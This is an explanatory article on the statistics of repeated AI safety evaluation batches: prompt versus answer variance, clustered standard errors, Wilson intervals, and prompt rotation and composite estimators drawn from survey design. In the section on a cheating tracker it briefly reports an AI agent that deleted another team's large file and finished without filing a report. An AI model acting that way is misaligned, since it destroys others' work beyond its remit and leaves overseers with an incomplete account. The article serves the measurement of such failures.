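# Statistical design of repeated evaluation batches for tracking model safety over time

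## What a series of safety tests tries to measure

A repeated safety evaluation is a test of an AI model's behaviour that a developer, an auditor or a public tracker runs on a schedule, usually to find out whether the behaviour has changed. Each run produces a percentage, which varies even when the model stays the same. Evaluators use statistical methods to estimate how large this variation is, which choices about prompts and timing affect it, and how far a result has to move before anyone should act on it. Most of these methods are decades old. Agronomists, foresters and social researchers have repeatedly studied the same plots and people since at least the 1940s, and they ran into many of the same problems.

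### One batch

A batch is one scheduled run of the test. The tester sends the model a set of prompts, such as requests for help with something harmful, and collects the answers. A grader then marks each answer safe or unsafe. The grader can be a person, but with hundreds of answers a week it is often another language model following written instructions. The failure rate is the share of answers that the grader marks unsafe.

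Take a tester who sends a model 500 prompts every week, collects one answer to each, and finds that about 4% of the answers are unsafe, which is 20 in a typical week. Rates of that size do turn up in practice. The security startup Gray Swan runs a public tracker of how often AI agents cheat on their tasks, and in December 2026 it put OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 0.8% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 4.1% across 25 scenarios, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. (One failure in 25 is already 4%, so a rate of 0.8% implies that Gray Swan ran the scenarios many times over.)

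The measured rate of unsafe answers can depend heavily on the grader. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, put 876 harmful prompts to four small open models, 20 times each, and had language models sort the answers into refusals, partial answers and full compliance. Two of these judges graded the same 35,005 answers, which came from two of the four models. Llama 3.1 70B found full compliance in 5.6% of them and Claude 3.5 Haiku in 8.3%. If partial answers also count as failures, the figures become 13.0% and 19.6%. Rates in a series are therefore comparable only if the grader and the definition of failure stay the same. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government-backed AI institutes, recommends keeping scoring criteria and graders the same when comparing results, and checking automated graders against human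 judgements on a representative sample. The guidance is mostly about capability tests, but this advice applies equally to safety tests.

A language model will often give different answers to the same prompt. It writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often less likely tokens are picked. Larsen's experiment ran each prompt 20 times, using four temperatures and five random seeds. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of prompts got a different label at least once.

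Answers can vary between attempts even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the most likely token and should therefore repeat itself. Larsen saw the label change across five attempts on 5% to 12% of prompts, and *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) found that gpt-4o-mini gave different outputs about a quarter of the time. A small part of Larsen's variation came from the judge, which gave mixed labels on 9 of the 154 prompts where one model, Qwen 2.5, gave five answers that matched character for character.

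The remaining variation seems to come mostly from arithmetic. Computers round as they add, so a sum depends very slightly on the order of the additions. Servers process many users' requests together, and the size of the group can change that order. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) credits this explanation to researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, who argue that the calculation can be perfectly repeatable for a given group of requests and still give a different result when a prompt lands in another group. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes cases where two candidate tokens are nearly tied. A difference in the last digit is then enough to swap them, and the rest of the answer can change as a result.

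Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature to make a series less noisy, unless the low temperature is what testers want to study. Lowering it changes the quantity being measured. In one of his examples, a model's average on a true/false test rises from two-thirds at the ordinary temperature to three-quarters at zero, because every question it gets right more than half the time becomes a certain pass. The effect is worse in a safety test, where a yes/no prompt that draws the unsafe answer 30% of the time would look perfectly safe at zero.

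Results within a batch vary for two reasons. Prompts differ in how likely the model is to fail on them (prompt variance), and the model's answer to any one prompt differs from try to try (answer variance). The same-prompt correlation, rho, is prompt variance as a share of total variance. It is 0 if the model is equally likely to fail on every prompt and 1 if it either always fails or never fails on each prompt.

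Suppose rho is 0.5 for the weekly batch of 500, a value chosen for illustration, and the tester puts the same prompts to the same model again five minutes later. About 10 of the 20 prompts that failed would fail again, and about 10 of the 480 that passed would now fail. The failure rate would still be around 4%, but about half of the failures would be new. Anyone who compared the lists of failed prompts instead of the rates would think a good deal had changed.

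### Level, change and average

People use a series of safety tests to estimate different quantities. An auditor checking a model against a limit wants the current failure rate. A developer who altered the system on Tuesday wants the change in that rate since Monday. The publisher of a public tracker may want the average rate over thirteen weeks for a quarterly report, with little concern for how it varied from week to week.

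With unlimited prompts one design would serve all of them. With 500 a week it won't. Dick Brus's textbook chapter *Repeated sample surveys for monitoring population parameters* works through the same problem for environmental surveys, in which locations play the part of prompts:

- To measure change, go back to the same places every time. A difficult prompt tends to be difficult on both occasions, so much of its difficulty drops out when the tester subtracts one result from the other.
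- To measure an average over time, pick new places every time. Thirteen weeks on the same 500 prompts yield 6,500 answers, but they explore only 500 prompts, and the later weeks partly repeat what the tester already knew.
- To measure the current level, a mixture can beat both. The prompts that the tester keeps link this week's result to earlier ones, which then sharpen it.

The tester has to decide before the series starts whether to measure the model's average safety over a period or changes in its safety over time, because nobody can go back and test last month's model. Drawing fresh prompts each week helps estimate a quarterly average but makes it harder to tell whether the model got worse in a particular month.

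### The prompts in the test and the prompts outside it

A second choice in reporting that "the failure rate is 4%" is whether the claim is about these 500 prompts or about prompts like them. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, makes this distinction for capability benchmarks. It defines benchmark accuracy as performance on a fixed benchmark, and generalized accuracy as performance on all potential test items similar to those in it. The safety counterparts are the fixed-set rate, which is the failure rate on exactly the prompts in the test, and the population rate, which is the failure rate over the wider population that the tester takes the prompts to represent.

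The same answers estimate these two rates with different precision. The usual measure of precision is the standard error, which is roughly how far a measured rate tends to fall from the true rate by chance. About 95% of the time, the measured rate falls within two standard errors of the true rate. For the population rate, the weekly batch has a standard error of 0.88 percentage points, so a measured rate of 4% gives a range of about 2.3% to 5.7%. For the fixed-set rate, the standard error is 0.62 points and the range is 2.8% to 5.2%.

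The extra uncertainty comes from the random choice of prompts. For example, if one prompt in thirteen is borderline and fails 52% of the time, while the others never fail, the population has a 4% failure rate and a rho of 0.5. A random set of 500 would contain about 38 borderline prompts, but it could easily contain 32 or 44, which would give a fixed-set rate of 3.3% or 4.6%. A tester estimating the population rate has to allow for this variation as well as the randomness in the answers. Only the randomness in the answers matters if the tester is interested in just these 500 prompts.

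There is a catch, which is that the tester can't get the 0.62 out of a single batch. Twenty failures in 500 look the same whether rho is 0 or 1, and somebody has to put at least some of the prompts to the model more than once to find out which. The ordinary textbook formula, applied to one answer per prompt, gives 0.88. That is right for the population rate and too cautious for the fixed-set rate. NIST's *New Report*, the announcement of the publication, shows this happening with real data: on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the simple formula produced much wider ranges for benchmark accuracy than a method suited to that target. It also notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy and not in generalized accuracy. (A regression model can narrow the generalized ranges further, at the price of more assumptions.)

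Most writers on the statistics of AI testing think the population rate is the one that matters. Miller treats the questions in a test as a random draw from an unseen "super-population". Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, accepts the fixed-set view only where the specific questions themselves matter, as with a driving theory test whose questions are public or a famous open problem in mathematics. The population rate seems right for comparing the abilities of two models.

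For tracking one model, though, a fixed set of prompts is more useful than Wang's examples suggest. If the true rate on the set changes, then something has changed, even if the set doesn't represent any wider group of prompts. But the tester doesn't learn how much the rate changed on other prompts, or whether it changed there when the rate on the set didn't.

The population rate usually describes a hypothetical population, since nobody drew the prompts at random from a list of all harmful requests. Larsen's prompts came from two public collections of plainly worded requests, so the population they represent excludes disguised requests and elaborate jailbreaks. The textbook chapter *Validity* explains that more items and better estimators reduce the error for items drawn in the same way, but they don't show that the score carries over to other wordings or to real use.

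### False alarms and power

Suppose the tester knows from a long history that the population rate is 4%, draws fresh prompts each week, and raises an alarm whenever 29 or more of the 500 answers are unsafe. That threshold is a measured rate of 5.8%, about two standard errors above 4%. A model that hasn't changed will still set off the alarm in about 3% of batches. This produces one or two false alarms a year with weekly batches, and eleven or twelve with daily batches.

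Power is the probability that the alarm goes off when the behaviour has changed, and it depends on the size of the change. If the true failure rate rises to 8%, a single batch has a 97% chance of triggering the alarm. At 6% the chance is about 60%, and at 5% it is 23%. With a fixed batch size, a higher alarm threshold reduces false alarms but also reduces power. Raising the threshold to 33 failures cuts false alarms to about one every five years, but lowers the chance of detecting a rise to 6% in a given week to about 31%.

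Miller's worked examples use the conventional 5% false-positive rate and 80% power. Under assumptions he calls fictional but reasonable, detecting a three-point difference between two models on a capability test takes about 970 questions. Published comparisons often fall short of this standard. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such calculations, includes a re-analysis of a public comparison of several models in which a third of the gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not statistically significant.

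### One model or a line of releases

The idea of a false alarm is useful only if "nothing has changed" is a sensible default, which depends on what the series tracks. If it tracks one named model whose weights (the numbers set by training) stay frozen, the rate should be flat, and an alarm means that something unexpected has happened, though not necessarily to the model. NAAIMES lists several ways a provider can serve a degraded model, including compressing the weights, bugs in the serving software and configuration changes. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that OpenAI warns that identical requests may give slightly different outputs over time, and that it supplies a "system fingerprint" for tracking such changes. A tester would do well to log this fingerprint with every batch.

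Two different models almost certainly have different failure rates if measured finely enough, so a test that shows only that the rate changed between releases adds little. Estimating the direction and size of the difference, with an uncertainty range, is more useful. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than the company's recent models did, and that it performed about as well as Mythos 5 in longer conversations.

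Product names make it hard to tell the two kinds of series apart. In an addendum to the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI compared the August 15 version of ChatGPT's default model with the update it launched on October 3, 2025. The update was part of an effort that OpenAI says cut undesired responses in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%. Someone running a weekly test of "ChatGPT" on such conversations that autumn could well have seen the rate of undesired responses drop in early October. That drop would be grounds for an investigation if the series were meant to track a frozen model, but an ordinary data point if it tracked whatever OpenAI serves under the name.

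## How much information one batch holds

The failure rate measured in a weekly batch can easily differ from the true rate by a percentage point, even when the test works perfectly. The typical error depends on the number of prompts, the number of answers per prompt and how similar the prompts are.

### Prompt variance and answer variance

Suppose the model has some probability p of answering a given prompt unsafely. The tester never sees p, only a grade, which is 1 for an unsafe answer and 0 for a safe one. Miller uses a standard result, the law of total variance, to split the variance of such grades into two parts:

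$$\text{Var}(\text{grade}) = \text{Var}(p) + \text{E}[p(1-p)]$$

The first term is the prompt variance. The second is the answer variance, because a yes/no outcome with probability p has variance p(1 − p). E stands for the average over prompts.

In the earlier case, one prompt in thirteen fails 52% of the time and the rest never fail. The average of p² is 0.52²/13, or 0.0208. Subtracting the square of the mean, 0.0016, leaves a prompt variance of 0.0192. The answer variance is 0.52 × 0.48/13, also 0.0192. Together they make 0.0384, or 0.04 × 0.96, the variance of any yes/no grade that averages 4%.

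Collecting K answers per prompt and averaging them divides the answer variance by K. Averaging over n prompts then divides everything by n:

$$\text{Var}(\text{batch mean}) = \frac{\text{prompt variance} + \text{answer variance}/K}{n}$$

For 500 prompts with one answer each, this is 0.0384/500. The square root is 0.0088, which gives the standard error of 0.88 percentage points.

Two answers to the same prompt get different grades with probability 2p(1 − p), so a tester who asks every prompt twice can estimate the answer variance as half the share of prompts with mixed grades. If 19 of the 500 prompts get one safe and one unsafe answer, the estimate is 0.019. Because 19 is a small count, repeating the whole batch once would only place rho between about 0.3 and 0.7.

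### Extra answers to the same prompt

More answers per prompt reduce only one of the two variances. For the weekly batch, the standard errors in percentage points are:

| Answers per prompt | Total answers | Population rate | Fixed-set rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 2,000 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 5,000 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| No limit | | 0.62 | 0 |

If the tester cares only about these 500 prompts, repeating them keeps improving the estimate. For the population rate, repetition soon stops helping. A thousand different prompts, each answered once, also give a standard error of 0.62, so doubling the number of prompts reduces the error as much as repeating the original 500 indefinitely.

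Rho limits how much extra answers can cut the variance. In Miller's example, prompt difficulty is spread evenly from 0 to 1, which makes rho one-third. A second answer per prompt then cuts the variance by a third, four answers cut it by half, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two-thirds. In the weekly batch, where rho is 0.5, the cuts are a quarter, three-eighths and a half. Miller advises against adding more answers once the answer variance divided by K is much smaller than the prompt variance.

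With a fixed budget of 500 answers, repeating prompts makes the estimate of the population rate worse. Asking 250 prompts twice gives a standard error of 1.07 points, and asking 100 prompts five times gives 1.52. That assumes new prompts are free, which they aren't, since somebody has to write and check them. Minimising the variance for a given total cost gives

$$K = \sqrt{\frac{\text{cost of a new prompt}}{\text{cost of an answer}} \times \frac{\text{answer variance}}{\text{prompt variance}}}$$

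If a new prompt costs nine times as much as collecting and grading one answer, and the variance between prompts equals the variance between answers to the same prompt, three answers per prompt is the best choice.

When the whole answer is a single token, such as "yes" or "no", Miller recommends recording the model's probability for the unsafe token instead of sampling an answer. This eliminates answer variance, because one reading gives the same result as averaging unlimited sampled answers. It doesn't help with most safety tests, where the grader has to read a full reply.

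Counting repeated answers to the same prompt as independent makes the standard error too small. Ten answers to each of 500 prompts make 5,000 grades, and the textbook formula then gives a standard error of 0.28 points, less than half the correct 0.65. Averaging the grades for each prompt and computing the standard error from the 500 averages avoids this mistake. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) notes that the testing framework Inspect averages repeated answers this way through its "epochs" setting.

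### Prompts that come in groups

Prompts can be related too. Testers often produce a large set by filling in a few templates ("explain how to make X") or by translating or rewording the same request. If the model fails on one prompt from a template, it is more likely to fail on others from that template.

Take a group of m answers, each with variance V, in which any two have correlation rho. The variance of their sum contains m variances and m(m − 1) covariances:

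$$\text{Var}(\text{sum}) = mV + m(m-1)\rho V = mV\,[1 + (m-1)\rho]$$

Independent answers would give just mV. The factor in brackets is the design effect, and dividing the number of answers by it gives the effective sample size. Repeated answers to the same prompt are a special case. Four answers to each of 500 prompts, with a rho of 0.5, have a design effect of 2.5, so the 2,000 answers hold as much information as 800 independent ones. The standard error for 800 independent answers is 0.69, as in the table.

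Suppose the tester built the 500 prompts from 25 templates, 20 from each. The correlation between two different prompts from one template can't exceed the same-prompt correlation, and will usually be much lower. Even at 0.05, the design effect is 1.95, which nearly halves the effective sample size. At 0.2 it is 4.8, so the 500 answers give only as much information as 104 independent ones, and the standard error rises from 0.88 to 1.92 points. Writing more prompts per template has limited value, because the effective sample size can't exceed the number of templates divided by the correlation, which is 125 at a correlation of 0.2.

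Real groups differ in size, and nobody knows the correlation in advance. Miller's clustered standard error needs neither equal groups nor a value for rho:

$$SE_{\text{clustered}}^2 = SE^2 + \frac{2}{n^2}\sum_{\text{pairs}}(a-r)(b-r)$$

Here SE is the ordinary standard error, r is the batch's failure rate, and a and b are the grades of two answers from the same group. For every such pair, the formula multiplies the two grades' differences from r. At a 4% failure rate, a pair of failures contributes 0.92, a failure and a pass contribute −0.04, and two passes contribute almost nothing, so the result depends mainly on how often failures share a group. If 20 failures come from four of the 25 templates, five from each, the clustered standard error is about 1.83 percentage points.

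Miller measured the difference for Anthropic models on three capability tests, but the same statistics apply to safety tests. DROP and RACE-H have several questions about each passage of text, while MGSM includes each maths question in ten languages. The last two columns below are calculated from Miller's ratios of standard errors. Squaring these ratios gives the design effect.

| Test | Questions | Groups | Clustered / ordinary standard error | Design effect | Effective sample size |
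|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 9.3 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 3.5 | about 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 1.2 | about 2,890 |

DROP has nearly three times as many questions as RACE-H but holds about a third as much information. MGSM is probably the closest to a typical safety set, in which the same harmful request often appears in several languages or disguises.

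With few groups, the clustered standard error is itself a rough estimate and tends to come out too small. Testers with 25 templates should at least multiply it by 2.06 instead of 1.96 when they compute a 95% range. (The larger number comes from the t distribution with 24 degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of groups.)

### Gray Swan's 25 scenarios

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker that Gray Swan (2026) launched on December 1, tests for cheating by giving AI agents ordinary tasks that offer a dishonest shortcut. In one example from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. A model's score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

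The number of runs behind each score is unclear. Faisal reports that Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times, but not how many variants there were. With one variant per scenario, each model would have 125 runs and every score would be a multiple of 0.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% fits, but GPT-6.2 Sol's 1.1% and Claude Opus 5.5's 4.1% don't, so at least some scenarios probably had more than one variant.

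Faisal quotes a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5, which is more informative than the run count would be. If it is a 95% range, it is about as wide as 140 independent runs would give, however many runs Gray Swan made.

More runs might or might not narrow that range. An agent that always cheats in one scenario and never in the other 24 scores 4%. So does an agent that cheats in 4% of its runs everywhere. For the agent with one weak spot, a fresh set of 25 scenarios could easily contain none like it, or three, and the standard error for scenarios in general is about 4 points no matter how many times the tester repeats each one. For the agent that cheats evenly, every extra run helps. Results for each scenario separate the two cases, and an average doesn't. (Comparing two models on the same 25 scenarios is a different and easier problem, because some of the difficulty cancels.)

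Attempts made by the same person can also form a group. Gray Swan's November 2026 competition, in which the public tried to break models' safeguards, collected 5.7 million attempts from 4,508 participants, or about 1,260 each. With groups this large, a correlation of only 0.01 between attempts by the same person produces a design effect of about 14, which reduces the effective sample size to roughly 420,000. It would be lower still if a few people made most of the attempts, which seems likely.

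### Asking safety prompts 100 times

A tester who runs each prompt only once or a few times will label many prompts safe even though the model sometimes fails on them. In 2026 an independent researcher, Keita Broadwater, ran several experiments to measure how common this is.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) tested GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B on 90 prompts from the safety benchmark AIR-BENCH 2024, five from each of 18 risk categories. Each model answered every prompt at temperature zero, first three times and then 100 times. For every model, fewer prompts were free of failures at 100 answers than at three. A second version of the study, *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026), describes a set of about 225 prompts. In that version,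 81.7% of the combinations of prompt and model had no failures in three answers. Broadwater writes that such prompts often failed later but gives no count.

The follow-up, *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026), started from five answers per prompt instead of three. It put all 5,694 AIR-BENCH prompts to two models five times, then ran a separate test with 150 answers per prompt. Of the 4,923 prompts that Qwen 2.5 7B had passed all five times, 790 (16%) failed at least once in the longer test. For Gemma 3n E4B, 214 of 5,610 (3.8%) did. On the 313 prompts of StrongREJECT, Qwen with no safety instructions passed 277 all five times, and 21 of those failed within 20 more answers. With a short safety instruction, 2 of 309 did.

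Numbers like these are to be expected, because a prompt that fails 2% of the time has a 94% chance of passing three attempts and a 90% chance of passing five, but a 95% chance of failing at least once in 150. Some of the later failures may also be grading errors, since grading 150 answers per prompt leaves many chances for error. One author graded 200 answers by hand and agreed with the automated grader on 80% of them.

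Broadwater's second version goes further and concludes that shallow tests systematically underestimate the failure rate. I think this conclusion is wrong, or at least doesn't follow from the sampling.

A prompt that fails 2% of the time counts as 2% in the expected overall failure rate, whether the tester asks it once or 150 times. The follow-up data are consistent with this. Qwen's overall failure rate was 7.50% with five answers per prompt and 7.54% with 150, and Gemma's was 0.63% in both cases.

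In the 90-prompt study, Gemma scored 0.978 out of 1 with three answers per prompt, but applying the same scoring rules to the 100-answer run gives about 0.88. Chance can't plausibly explain a gap that large on the same prompts, so something else probably differed between the two runs.

The follow-up also gives some idea of realistic values for rho. If failure probabilities vary between prompts according to a beta distribution, a common model for such variation, the numbers of prompts that failed in the two runs imply a same-prompt correlation of roughly 0.6 for Qwen and 0.3 to 0.5 for Gemma. At values like these, a long run on a few prompts gives little information about the population rate. Broadwater collected 9,000 answers per model at temperature zero, but with 90 prompts and a rho of 0.5 the effective sample size can't exceed 180.

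Repeating each prompt many times is better suited to finding weak spots. In the follow-up, Broadwater and Broadwater tested a way to do this with fewer answers. They trained a model on the five-answer results to predict which clean prompts were most likely to fail later. Of the 10% of clean prompts it ranked most likely to fail for Qwen, 41% failed in the longer run, compared with 16% of all clean prompts. Choosing the clean prompts most similar in meaning to known failures worked almost as well. A tester who does this should keep the extra answers out of the weekly rate, because they come from prompts picked for being risky.

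The success of that simple method also suggests that the prompts may not be independent. If similar prompts fail together, the 5,694 prompts hold less information than the same number of independent prompts would. They fall into 314 categories of about 18 prompts each, and a correlation of 0.1 within categories would give a design effect of 2.7.

### Small batches and low rates

The usual 95% range is the measured rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. In *Don’t Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue that this range works for benchmarks with thousands of examples but is usually much too narrow for small ones.

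Low failure rates make the problem worse, because the tester has to estimate the standard error from the same few failures. A batch that happens to contain too few failures underestimates both the failure rate and the standard error. With 50 independent prompts and a true rate of 4%, 13% of batches contain no failures, and the formula gives a range of zero width. Across all batches, the nominal 95% range contains the true rate only about 87% of the time.

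With 500 independent prompts, the range contains the true rate in about 93% of batches. It lies entirely below the true rate in about 6% of batches and entirely above it in about 1%, though a safety tester would presumably rather overestimate the rate than underestimate it.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend other frequentist and Bayesian methods. A convenient one is the Wilson interval, which includes every possible true rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the measured rate, with the standard error calculated from that true rate. Suppose the weekly batch has 20 failures in 500, a measured rate of 4%. A true rate of 6% would have a standard error of 1.06 points, so the measured rate is only 1.9 standard errors away and the interval includes 6%. The full Wilson interval runs from 2.6% to 6.1%, while the ordinary formula gives 2.3% to 5.7%. For two failures in 50, the Wilson interval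 runs from 1.1% to 13.5%, while the ordinary formula gives −1.4% to 9.4%, even though a failure rate can't be negative.

The Wilson interval doesn't account for grouped prompts by itself, so a common remedy is to replace the number of answers in its formula with the effective sample size. For 500 prompts from 25 templates with a correlation of 0.2 within templates, the effective sample size is 104, and the interval for a measured rate of 4% becomes 1.6% to 9.7%.

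## Reusing, replacing or rotating the test prompts

A weekly batch of 500 prompts estimates the population rate with a standard error of 0.88 percentage points. A comparison between two weeks includes the error of both batches, but some of it cancels if the batches share prompts. The tester can ask the same 500 prompts every week, draw 500 new ones, or keep some and replace the rest, and rho determines how much this choice affects the error of the comparison.

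### Measuring a change

Suppose the tester subtracts last week's failure rate from this week's. The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance, which measures how much the two rates tend to move together:

$$\text{Var}(A - B) = \text{Var}(A) + \text{Var}(B) - 2\,\text{Cov}(A, B)$$

Each rate has variance s²/n, where s² is the total variance of one grade (0.0384 in the running example) and n is the number of prompts. Answers to two unrelated prompts have no covariance. Two answers to the same prompt have a covariance of rho × s², which is what a correlation of rho means. The two batches have overlap × n prompts in common, and each batch mean divides its total by n, so the covariance of the two means is overlap × rho × s²/n. That gives

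$$\text{Var}(\text{change}) = \frac{2s^2\,(1 - \text{overlap} \times \rho)}{n}$$

*On reuse of clusters in repeated studies* (Kolenikov and Angeles, 2005) derives the same formula for household surveys and notes that full overlap always gives the smallest variance. For the weekly batch, the standard error of a change is 1.24 points with fresh prompts, 1.07 with half overlap and 0.88 with full overlap. A tester using fresh prompts would need 1,000 a week to match the precision of 500 reused prompts.

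The tester only gets this benefit by comparing the batches prompt by prompt. Say that a fixed set of 500 prompts produced 20 failures last week and 30 this week. Treated as two separate samples, the rise of 2 points has a standard error of about 1.4 points and could easily be chance. But suppose the records show that 15 prompts went from safe to unsafe and 5 went the other way. If the model hadn't changed, a flip in either direction would be equally likely, and a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5 would happen only about 4% of the time. (This is McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes/no results.)

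Miller recommends a more general version, which also works when each prompt has several answers. The tester subtracts one score from the other for each prompt and computes a standard error from the 500 differences. In this example, the standard error is 0.89 points. Readers can't do this with only the two published rates, so Miller asks developers to publish the paired differences, their standard errors and the correlation between the two sets of scores.

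His example of the benefit of pairing contains an error. He takes two models whose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 with a correlation of 0.5, and reports that pairing cuts the variance by a third, from 1/6 to 1/9. His formula gives 1/12, which is a cut of a half. He also used 1/9 to calculate that detecting a three-point difference takes about 970 questions, which should be about 730.

Reuse can also help when the tester keeps the templates but writes new prompts from them. The Demographic and Health Surveys, which collect health data in developing countries, return to the same communities about every five years but pick new households each time. Kolenikov and Angeles describe the gains in precision from this kind of design as minor and see its main value in lower costs. A safety tester may gain more precision, since a template that was difficult last week is probably still difficult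 this week. With 500 prompts from 25 templates and a correlation of 0.2 within templates, the estimated weekly change has a standard error of 2.72 points if the templates are new each week. The standard error is 1.11 if the tester keeps the templates and writes new prompts, and 0.88 if the tester repeats the same prompts.

### Measuring an average

Reusing prompts makes an average over time less precise. Twelve weeks of fresh prompts yield 6,000 independent answers and a standard error of 0.25 points. Twelve weeks on the same 500 prompts also yield 6,000 answers, but each prompt has 12 of them, so the design effect is 1 + 11 × 0.5, or 6.5. The 6,000 answers are then equivalent to only 923 independent ones, and the standard error is 0.64 points. Another year of testing on the same prompts would barely reduce it, because variation between the 500 prompts alone contributes 0.62 points.

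All of this applies to the population rate. The fixed-set rate has a standard error of only 0.18 points. The same 6,000 answers therefore give a failure rate of 4%, with a range of about ±0.35 points for the test prompts themselves and about ±1.3 points for requests like them.

The table compares four designs for estimating the population rate, each with 500 answers a week. In the third row's design, a prompt stays in the test for four weeks, leaves for eight and returns for four. This pattern comes from a US government survey described below.

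| Design | New prompts per week | Standard error of a week-to-week change | Standard error of a 12-week average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh prompts | 500 | 1.24 | 0.25 |
| Half replaced each week | 250 | 1.07 | 0.31 |
| Four weeks in, eight out, four in | about 63 | 0.98 | 0.39 |
| Same prompts | 0 | 0.88 | 0.64 |

The designs in the middle rows look like good trade-offs. Replacing half the prompts brings the error of the average close to the minimum, and the four-eight-four pattern does nearly as well with an eighth as many new prompts as the first design.

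The fresh design is hard to keep supplied with prompts. It uses 26,000 a year, and AIR-BENCH 2024, the 5,694-prompt benchmark that Broadwater used, would last eleven weeks. The prompts also have to come from the same source every week. If the people writing them become more inventive over the year, the failure rate will rise even though the model hasn't changed. A tester can avoid this by writing a large bank of prompts before the series starts and drawing from it at random.

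Costs can change which design is best. Kolenikov and Angeles consider surveys in which finding someone a second time costs more than recruiting someone new. The best design for measuring a change is then to reuse everyone if rho, the correlation between a person's two answers, is high enough to justify the extra cost, and nobody otherwise. Prompts are cheaper to reuse than to replace, so reuse both saves money and measures the change more precisely. If a new prompt costs nine times as much as an answer, two weeks on the same prompt cost 11 units and two weeks on fresh prompts cost 20. For the same money, and with a rho of 0.5, the variance of the estimated change is 3.6 times as large with fresh prompts.

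At those prices, using each prompt three times gives the long-run average its lowest variance, matching the earlier formula for answers per prompt. Using each prompt once is no longer the best choice, and keeping the same prompts for all 12 weeks is slightly worse still. If the three answers to each prompt are spread over three consecutive weeks, neighbouring batches also share two-thirds of their prompts.

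### Combining old and new prompts

Partial replacement gives the tester a better estimate of this week's failure rate than the plain average of this week's 500 answers. The tester knows from last week's results whether the repeated prompts were easier or harder than that batch as a whole, and a composite estimator uses this information.

Suppose last week's batch had 20 failures in 500, or 4.0%. The tester keeps 250 of those prompts, which happened to include 13 of the failures (5.2%), and adds 250 new ones. This week 14 of the kept prompts fail (5.6%) and 9 of the new ones (3.6%), so the plain rate is 4.6%. The composite estimate takes three steps:

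1. Correct the rate on the kept prompts. They were 1.2 points more difficult than last week's batch as a whole. With a rho of 0.5, about half of that gap should persist, so the tester subtracts 0.6 points from 5.6% and gets 5.0%.
2. Take the rate on the new prompts as it stands, 3.6%.
3. Average the two, giving more weight to the more precise one. The corrected rate gets 53% of the weight and the new prompts get 47%, which makes 4.3%.

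The standard error falls only slightly, from 0.88 points to 0.85, which reduces the variance by about 7%. Repeating the procedure every week, with each estimate building on the one before, increases that reduction by only half a percentage point.

Jessen worked this out for agricultural surveys in 1942, for two rounds of a survey. In a paper from 1950, *Sampling on Successive Occasions with Partial Replacement of Units*, Patterson extended the theory to any number of rounds, and *Sampling Techniques* (1977), William Cochran's textbook, covers both cases. The share of prompts to keep for the best estimate of the current level is

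$$\text{best overlap} = \frac{\sqrt{1 - \rho^2}}{1 + \sqrt{1 - \rho^2}}$$

and the variance is then (1 + √(1 − rho²))/2 times that of the plain rate. At a rho of 0.5, the best overlap is 46%, but anything near half does about as well. Kolenikov and Angeles report that Jessen found gains in efficiency of between 22% and 45%. By his formula, gains that large need a correlation of roughly 0.8 or more. A farm's acreage probably changes little from one year to the next, whereas a single yes/no grade from a language model contains a lot of chance.

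Composite estimation helps somewhat more when estimating a change. With half overlap, the tester has two estimates of the change. One comes from the prompts used in both weeks, and the other, which is noisier, compares this week's new prompts with those dropped after last week. Subtracting one week's failure rate from the other's weights these estimates equally. At a rho of 0.5, the best weights are two-thirds for the first and one-third for the second, which reduce the standard error from 1.07 points to 1.01.

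### The US Current Population Survey

The Current Population Survey, the source of the US unemployment rate, samples about 60,000 eligible households a month. Each household is in the survey for four months, out for eight and in again for four. Each month's sample therefore has eight groups of households, one in each of the eight months of participation. Six of the eight groups return the next month, so three-quarters of the sample carries over. According to *Effects of composite weights on some estimates from the current population survey*, half of the sample is also the same as in the same month a year earlier. The eight-month gap lets the Bureau of Labor Statistics make good year-on-year comparisons without interviewing any household for sixteen months in a row.

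The design follows from a precision target for changes. When unemployment is 6%, a difference of 0.2 percentage points between two consecutive months should be statistically significant at the 10% level. To get more out of the overlap, the BLS has used its current composite estimator since 1998. McIllece (2022), in *Optimizing the Current Population Survey Composite Estimator*, sets it out in full. Leaving aside one adjustment, it is

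$$\text{estimate}_t = (1 - K) \times \text{direct}_t + K \times (\text{estimate}_{t-1} + \text{change}_t)$$

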